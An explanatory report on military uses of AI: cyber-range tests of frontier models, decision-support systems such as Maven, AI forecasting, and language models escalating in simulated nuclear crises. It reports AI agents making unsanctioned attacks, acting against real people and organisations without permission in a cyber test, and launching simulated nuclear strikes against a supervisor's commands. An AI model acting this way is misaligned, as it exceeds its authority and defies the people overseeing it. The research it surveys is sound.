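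Mission command is less certain to work when the subordinate is a machine. A lieutenant who loses contact can often tell that an order no longer makes sense, or that the commander would never have wanted it carried out in a particular way. Current AI agents are less dependable at this. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its blog that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. AISI had also disclosed that agents acted against real people and organisations without permission during a cyber test. A commander would have good reason to give such an agent a narrower task than a lieutenant would get. Daniels treats soldiers' trust in AI as a separate problem from acquiring the technology, and an army that acquired AI without gaining its soldiers' trust in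 it might keep its machines under tight central control even where the network is bad.

### Cyber offence against cyber defence

Attackers currently have a structural advantage in cyberspace because they need to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that defenders have to protect. Burdette and colleagues think AI could begin to reverse this advantage by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software.

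Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If AI tools remove 90 of the flaws, that chance falls to 40%. But if AI also raises the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw to 20%, the chance of finding at least one is 89%, so the defender has gained very little from removing the 90 flaws.

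RAND's researchers also warn that the defenders' own AI becomes a target. An enemy who takes control of the AI system that monitors a network may gain access to the entire network.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a test in which models attack a simulated company network with weak defences. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

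Two models had defeated Zero Energy by December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with an expert-reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. Each model was given an objective and no human help. The success counts below are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

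| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The drop in cost is at least as important for a defence ministry, because an attacker with $100,000 could pay for nearly 600 runs at the median cost.

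The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI responded to the attack, and one standard set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, though no login details. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do from partly inside a network than of whether they could get in from outside or avoid an alert security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same point, but also notes that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

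Results were more mixed in a separate test by Irregular, a company that tests AI security. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any at the top "Elite" level. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, of which it solved 14%, so the difficulty labels may be unreliable for AI.

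Safeguards might keep these abilities from most attackers only briefly. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, anyone could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. But AISI warned that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that began in the spring.

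Defenders can use the same skills. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws that the organisers had inserted. The systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software and supplied repairs for 11. The average task cost about $152. In 2026, AISI's own engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their research platform.

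Armed forces are likely to find more software flaws than they repair, as in the DARPA results. A repair has to work without breaking anything else, and somebody has to install it. The National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. A navy can't easily do that for a ship at sea whose software needs months of safety testing, and some old equipment will never receive the repair.

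The main weakness in RAND's judgement as a forecast for 2030 is that cleaner new code helps only after it replaces old code, and much of the software armed forces will use in 2030 is already in service. Attackers can use a better model on the day it appears. RAND may well be right about the 2040s, but attackers seem likely to gain more over the next four years, especially against old systems that nobody watches closely.

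Others doubt there is a single balance to forecast. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI would change each. It lists 44 likely effects and concludes they don't all favour one side. A company with modern cloud systems and a good security team could become safer while a hospital or an army's supply depot becomes easier to attack.

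### NATO's technology trends

The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, which is advisory, not official NATO policy, names a "race for AI and quantum superiority" as one of six broad trends. Its main judgements about that race are that good data will remain essential, countries will compete hard for skilled people, and allies will need to pool their expertise and resources. It focuses much less on who would win a battle.

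According to the NATO study, combining AI with robots mostly gives armed forces more options short of open war. The scientists expect attacks in cyberspace and space to increase significantly and become harder to detect and trace. They also think these attacks are increasingly likely to set off physical fighting. Burdette and colleagues are more hopeful about cyber defence, but the two groups may have different targets in mind. Better code protects the organisations that install it, while NATO's scientists worry about power grids and financial systems across 32 countries.

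The two studies agree that buying the technology is the easier part of adopting it. RAND says that exploiting AI will be as much an organisational challenge as a technological one. NATO wants future equipment to be "interoperable by design", because allies will have unequal access to technology and different rules for using it.

Lanchester's equations show how much that could matter. Suppose three allies each have 100 of the 300 cheap drones and can't share targets or coordinate an attack. If each fleet fights the 100 costly systems in turn, the allies have a combined strength of 3 × 100² = 30,000 instead of 90,000. They lose all 300 drones, and the enemy still has 50 systems.

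## How do armed forces use AI in planning and foresight?

Armed forces use AI for three kinds of planning. Operational planning covers a fight in the coming hours or months, including which targets to strike and how to supply units. Force planning covers what to buy and whom to recruit for the 2030s. Foresight means scanning for trends, writing scenarios and making forecasts. AI is most advanced in operational planning, probably in part because operational planners soon find out whether it works. They often learn within days that a target was a bad choice, whereas force planners may wait fifteen years to learn that a purchase was a mistake.

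### One plan, from sensor to decision

A headquarters trying to stop a mobile missile launcher from attacking a port might use a decision-support system, software that gathers information and proposes targets or options to a commander. The US military's main one is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. According to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and identifies possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles.

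The first errors come from the data. If a mobile launcher drives off at 40 km/h just after a satellite photographs it, it can be 27 km away when the picture reaches an analyst 40 minutes later. Image-recognition software then marks anything that resembles a launcher, so it may mark a decoy or miss a real launcher under a net.

Next, the system combines the image with other reports. Suppose the staff start with a 20% chance that the object is a launcher. A radio intercept that is four times as likely with a launcher there as without one raises the chance to 50%, and a second, independent report of the same strength raises it to 80%. But if the second report is only an ally's summary of the same intercept, the chance should stay at 50%. Software that doesn't track where reports come from will count the evidence twice, and the commander's screen won't show the error.

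The software then matches the target with units that could reach it, comparing range, fuel, ammunition and flight time. A language model might write up the results as three options: strike with rockets, send a drone for a closer look, or move air defences to the port. The software can only use the data somebody has entered, so it may assign an aircraft that another commander is counting on. The write-up may also leave out a caveat, such as an analyst's note that the object could be a decoy.

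Officers check the options against the law, the danger to civilians and the supply situation, and the commander chooses. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. They may still accept a machine's suggestion too readily, and a commander who sees three options may not think of a fourth. If the person recording the damage after a strike wrongly logs the launcher as destroyed, the next plan will leave the port exposed.

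### Maven and its counterparts

Maven began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery. In May 2024, the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract, worth up to $480 million, to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to $1.3 billion. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding.

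*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system's users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during the war with Iran, which took place between those months.

Stanley was much less satisfied with logistics. The Pentagon has tended to underestimate how long wars last, and its systems don't yet connect a unit's needs with suppliers and purchasing well enough to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. An armed force that finds targets faster than it can replace missiles will run out sooner.

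*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. A single system is easier to maintain and lets commands share a picture of the battle, but a fault in it can mislead all of them at once. The Pentagon also depends on its suppliers. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the model's safety guardrails.

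NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said it completed the purchase only six months after stating its requirement, but did not announce a price.

Other American tools go further in drafting plans. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a system whose AI agents help staffs write and test campaign plans, starting with the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In a US Air Force experiment that year, software produced courses of action in seconds, while officers took about 15 minutes, but Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the software's plans were workable. The Air Force later reported from another experiment in the series that 97% of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human teams' plans. This comparison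 favours the software because the best program was selected after the event, and the teams were solving narrow problems.

Evidence about China comes mostly from procurement notices, patents and academic papers, which show what the armed forces want and what researchers say they have built. In 2024, researchers at China's Joint Operations College described an "AI commander" that directs forces in computer simulations. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, too little for any serious planning, so the comparison is weak evidence of quality.

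More is publicly known about how armed forces use AI in war than in peacetime. Ukraine's Delta system puts drone video and reports from the front on a shared map. In Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender that, according to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputed that account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

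### Language models for staff work

The US military's general-purpose language-model service, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and passed one million users in two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The service added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. In September, the Pentagon counted more than two million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The department has just over three million personnel, so most of them must have tried it.

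GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, some of it sensitive. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that officials don't intend to use its models for combat. In the best-documented planning example, an exercise, nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the service to produce a complete operations order in six weeks. The Pentagon told Congress that this normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. However, no second team wrote the same order without AI for comparison, and an order written quickly may still be poor.

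BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes service members who found GenAI.mil useful for memos, slides and award paperwork but doubted it could do much more. Others worried about invented answers and about its use of cached Google search results to check itself.

### Force planning

Force planners could use AI to compare purchases by simulating many battles, but there is little public evidence that it has changed what anyone buys. If planners simulate 10,000 battles to choose between missiles and drones, they can estimate the chance of winning with drones to within about one percentage point. But if they assume that 75% of drones hit their targets, and enemy jamming in 2035 cuts that to 15%, all 10,000 battles contain the same mistake, and running more simulations won't correct it.

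The best data on how weapons perform is often classified, which makes AI harder to train. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. In September 2026, the department was asking Congress to fund government-owned data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

### Scanning for trends

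NATO used "AI-assisted horizon scanning tools" in the research for its *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023*. NATO Allied Command Transformation ran the project from October 2022 to November 2023, holding seven workshops, a conference and a seminar with 800 participants in all. The team identified 170 trends and reduced them to seven drivers, including climate breakdown and an international order in transition.

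Horizon scanning means searching for early signs of change. Typically, software collects news, patents and research papers, groups documents on similar subjects, and flags groups that are growing quickly. It processes far more documents than any team could read. But an important new development may appear in only a handful of documents, and a tool sensitive enough to flag it will also flag hundreds of fads. People still have to choose which developments to focus on. NATO's team chose with "the most demanding outcomes" in mind, so the seven drivers are intentionally weighted towards danger.

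The command's summary, *Navigating the Future* (2024), credits the tools but doesn't separate the trends they found from those that participants suggested, so a reader can't tell how much the software added. In principle, analysts could test a tool by giving it only documents from before 2012 and checking whether it flags neural networks, which US intelligence largely missed that year. The test wouldn't be valid for a modern language model, because its training data includes later text.

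### AI against human forecasters

Forecasts are easier to check, and AI has improved very quickly at making them. ForecastBench, the most widely cited test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs the test. Half the questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of conflict events, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

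The score is based on the gap between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Institute squares each gap, averages the squares, takes the square root, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100, with adjustments for difficulty. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. When the benchmark began in 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat every model.

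In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. The company has an interest in the result, but its point is fair, and the Institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

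Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters see a market price from ten days before the deadline, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, that copying this price would score 70.9. The benchmark's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6 and superforecasters scored 75.6, so both seem to have improved on the price. This matters to a defence ministry because most of its questions about an adversary's plans have no market.

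The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which professionals and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its head-to-head score compares the probabilities each side gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20, meaning it gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the score was −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a difference of about 0.3%, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. However, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

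In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that they are now close.

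The cup covers four months, but foresight studies look years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over such periods, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. An intelligence service could reasonably use AI today to estimate whether a ceasefire will last until spring, but it has no comparable evidence for using AI to estimate the chance of a war by 2035.

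Scenarios can't be scored in this way, and Harford argues that they are valuable partly because they bring experts and decision-makers together to think. Officials who ask a language model for five scenarios may get good ones but miss that benefit.

### Shared blind spots

If many military staffs use similar models, they may all miss the same threat. Suppose ten staffs each have a 20% chance of missing a threat. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same model and accept its answer, the chance is 20%.

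Computer scientists call the problem of many users relying on the same tool algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal idea to 2021 work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which showed that a shared tool can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because it fails for all of them at once. An alliance faces the same trade-off. Each member might sensibly choose the best model available, but if they all chose the same one, they would lose the benefit of a second opinion.

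Copies of a single model make very similar mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model answered 50 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. If r is the correlation, n such agents are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters, so ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%. The difference was within the margin of error, so adding nine agents did not measurably improve accuracy.

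Buying models from several companies should help armed forces avoid shared errors, but perhaps less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as causes. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors that correlate at about 0.86.

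*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much monoculture researchers find depends on what they think independent models would do, and on which models and questions they choose. Even unrelated forecasters, for example, will tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Studies that account for chance agreement provide better evidence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict for each pair. A staff that consults Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil therefore probably gets fewer than three independent opinions.

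These experiments used forecasts and test questions, so their results may not apply to scenarios. Human scenario writers already borrow from each other, so a ministry needs to know how much AI adds to that overlap. NATO could measure this at its next workshop by having half the teams list the dangers they foresee before they open the software and the other half afterwards, then counting how many dangers appear on only one list.

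## How do language models behave in simulated crises?

A crisis simulation is a game in which players make decisions for states in an invented confrontation. Armed forces have long run such games with officers and officials, and in the past few years researchers have also run them with language models. A prompt describes a country, its history and the crisis so far, and lists the available actions. The model replies with some reasoning and a chosen action, which the researchers score by how far it escalates the conflict.

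In most of these experiments, models sometimes threaten or use nuclear weapons. How often depends heavily on the game's rules and the prompt's wording, so the headline figures need careful reading.

### How the scoring works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that later researchers have reused. A single model plays eight countries, which are loosely based on real ones and named after colours. On each of 14 simulated days, the model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning for each country, then picks up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model summarises the consequences, and the summary is included in the next day's prompts.

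Each action scores from −2 points for a peaceful step, such as opening negotiations, to 60 for a nuclear strike. In a simplified example, one country takes one action per turn for five turns, doing nothing scores 0, and imposing sanctions scores 12.

| Invented game | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant sanctions | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
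| Sudden nuclear strike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 12 |

Both games average 12, although only one ends in a nuclear strike. If the country in the second game had spent its first four turns on peace talks, its average would fall to 10.4 and it would look calmer than the country in the first. An average doesn't show the worst action or how often it happens, which a government would care about most.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral version of the game ten times with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six across eight countries and ten games. If their average score of 6.37 is per country per day, as their daily figures suggest, nuclear strikes contributed only about 5% of it, so a safeguard that prevented every strike and changed nothing else would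 barely have lowered the average.

### The early experiments

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting scenarios (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack), for 150 games in total. All five models escalated, often suddenly and with no clear pattern. They tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons. These models are now obsolete. Also, the same model played every country in each game, so the results can't show how a model would treat a different kind of opponent.

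Somewhat newer models did no better. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues tested 12 of them in 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. They saw models launch simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a two-move game about a confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, then had language models simulate the same teams. The game had no nuclear options. The models' choices resembled the experts' overall but could be more aggressive, and they shifted when details of the scenario changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites this result. The models' choices barely changed even when the prompt described the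 players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to imitate a particular adversary.

According to Elbaum and Panter, seven models in CSIS's 2025 benchmark of foreign policy decisions answered questions based on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, for a total of 66,000 question-answer pairs. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or the United Kingdom. Each question stood alone and no opponent replied, so the benchmark measures first reactions and can't show how a crisis would develop.

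### Nuclear crisis games at King's College London

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more recent models play against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models could choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value of up to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

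In 95% of the games, at least one side took an action rated 450 or higher, the level of a limited nuclear strike on a military target. No model chose any of the eight concessions. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and its highest action was typically to move nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight and typically went as far as threatening cities. Some of the deadline games also put the regime's survival at stake, so Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not explain the whole change.

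The widely reported 95% figure counts some moves in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Payne scored threats to destroy cities at 850 and 950, higher than a limited strike, so these threats count as "tactical use". Claude described one of them as "staying below actual nuclear use". The effect on the figure is probably small, since Payne reports only three cases of such threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

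The length of the games matters more. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move independently had a 9% chance of reaching a value of 450 or more, about 95% of games would include at least one such move. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that no model chose such actions in more than 11% of its moves, which is consistent with the 9% rate. Six of the 30 options have a value of 450 or more, so a model choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

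The critique focuses on Payne's accident rule. Once a country had at least announced that it was considering nuclear weapons, each of its moves had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Accidents never made a move milder. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two games and a set of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Some press coverage missed this distinction. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, for example, presented the accidents as cases where models went further than their own reasoning justified.

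### A larger nuclear benchmark

Jensen and colleagues asked models far more questions, but the models faced no opponent. The researchers' benchmark is a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, the company building the Thunderforge planning system. Scale AI introduced it on 3 December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

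Half of the scenarios were about escalation. In these, models chose among five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options made up from 8% of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (the Chinese model GLM), compared with 40% if choices were random. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58%), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%).

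The models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question with the options in a new order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 24% of the prompts, and DeepSeek did so on 42%.

Models' choices also varied by country. On average, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This may partly reflect real doctrine. Pakistan, which ranked second, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In CSIS's 2025 benchmark, by contrast, models were most aggressive on behalf of the United States and the United Kingdom. The two benchmarks tested different models with different questions, so they don't show a trend, but their results are a good reason not to assume that models have a fixed bias for or against any country.

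All the prompts were in English, and none of the eight models is among the strongest available in December 2026. GPT-5.2, for example, came out well before GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because models that presumably learned from much the same strategic literature differ widely, and GPT-5.2 was cautious in some of Payne's games and extremely aggressive in others.

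League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that language models escalate simulated crises because of the goals researchers assign them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, so this is weak evidence, but the effect is large and easy to test.

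Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions while its opponent kept escalating would lose territory, so it isn't very surprising that none did. In one scenario, the models were told that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in that scenario, which looks more like compliance with the briefing than a general tendency to choose nuclear war. The result still matters because a frightened government might brief a model in similar terms during a real crisis.

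Action menus may also lead models to use force, because they offer a nuclear strike every turn and leave out much of what diplomats do. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. In arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the menu proposed conditional cooperation. Most of the alternatives that models proposed were close to a listed option. Of the 12 that clearly departed from a model's usual answer, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. A menu therefore seems to distort the results somewhat, but League and Dawson's simulation still ended in nuclear war without one.

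A model that recognises a scenario as a game may also treat nuclear war as a move without real consequences. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, and the models still escalated, but the scenario was not very convincing because its countries were named after colours. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, while all nine models in the study answered when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. The game framing clearly removes some refusals, but researchers would need to present the same detailed crisis both as real and as a game to learn whether it also makes models more aggressive.

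League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate two of these explanations. One model would play the same scenario in four versions, with goals either assigned or self-chosen and moves either picked from a menu or free-form. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 300 games, each comparison would be between two groups of 150, which would very probably reveal a difference as large as nuclear use in 20% of games versus 40%.

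### How much instructions and training change behaviour

A short instruction can make a weak model escalate much less. When Elbaum and Panter told Mistral to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 1 to nearly 0 cut the score by 48%. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

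The de-escalation instruction also reduced the number of nuclear actions from about six to zero. That is encouraging, but a model that launched a nuclear strike in a quarter of its games would still complete ten games without one about 6% of the time. The scoring also doesn't account for whether countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would score very well. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but ten runs per setting with one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion.

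Wording can also make nuclear answers more common. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Some models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the study with the academic game. In the scenario that study used, only the models' side had nuclear weapons and a launch would win without retaliation.

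Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the preferred ones, may make models less likely to escalate. GPT-4-Base, the only model in the 2024 games without this training, was the most escalatory. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), took this as a sign that such training is important. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4-Base could handle only short prompts and so didn't see the full list of past actions, though Rivera and colleagues found that this made no significant difference.

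Payne suspects that human feedback also explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, but can't confirm this without details of OpenAI's training. Even near the top of the scale, the model tried to limit its strikes to military targets. If Payne is right, the training made nuclear use less likely but did not rule it out.

### How people compare

Human players have also started nuclear wars in games. Proud Prophet, a US wargame held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). The result shocked its players and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Language models don't always escalate that far. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes model games in which nuclear strikes usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates,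 pauses and hard bargaining.

Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use than games that relied more on people. Emery studied software that predates language models, so escalation in simulated crises may come from how designers build computerised games as well as from the models.

As Payne notes, the rate of nuclear use in the King's College games was remarkably high by historical standards. But leaders in real crises know that millions of people could die, a risk that players in games do not face. A fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had a human group. Without one, nobody can say whether nuclear threats in 23% of answers would be unusual for human experts.

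Two other studies show how researchers could fill the gap. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions as human MBA participants in four geopolitical simulations. This is the right design, though business students are a poor substitute for generals. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models bargain over Greenland. It had no human players, but it proposes giving policy students or experts the same roles and eight actions.

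### Advice to real leaders

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. They are right, but models are worth studying as advisers even if they are poor stand-ins for leaders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed in some form to keeping people in control of nuclear use. A model could still influence a decision to use nuclear weapons by shaping the options that reach a president. Its influence would depend on how officials respond to its advice, which neither Payne's games nor the nuclear benchmark measured.

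The most useful finding for a military staff is that the models' advice is unstable. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time when asked the same question, an officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. If five officers each ask once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will, and they may then mistake chance variation for a real difference in analysis and argue over it. Staffs can reduce this problem by asking repeatedly, changing the wording and reporting the full spread of answers. Lowering the temperature would make the answers more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

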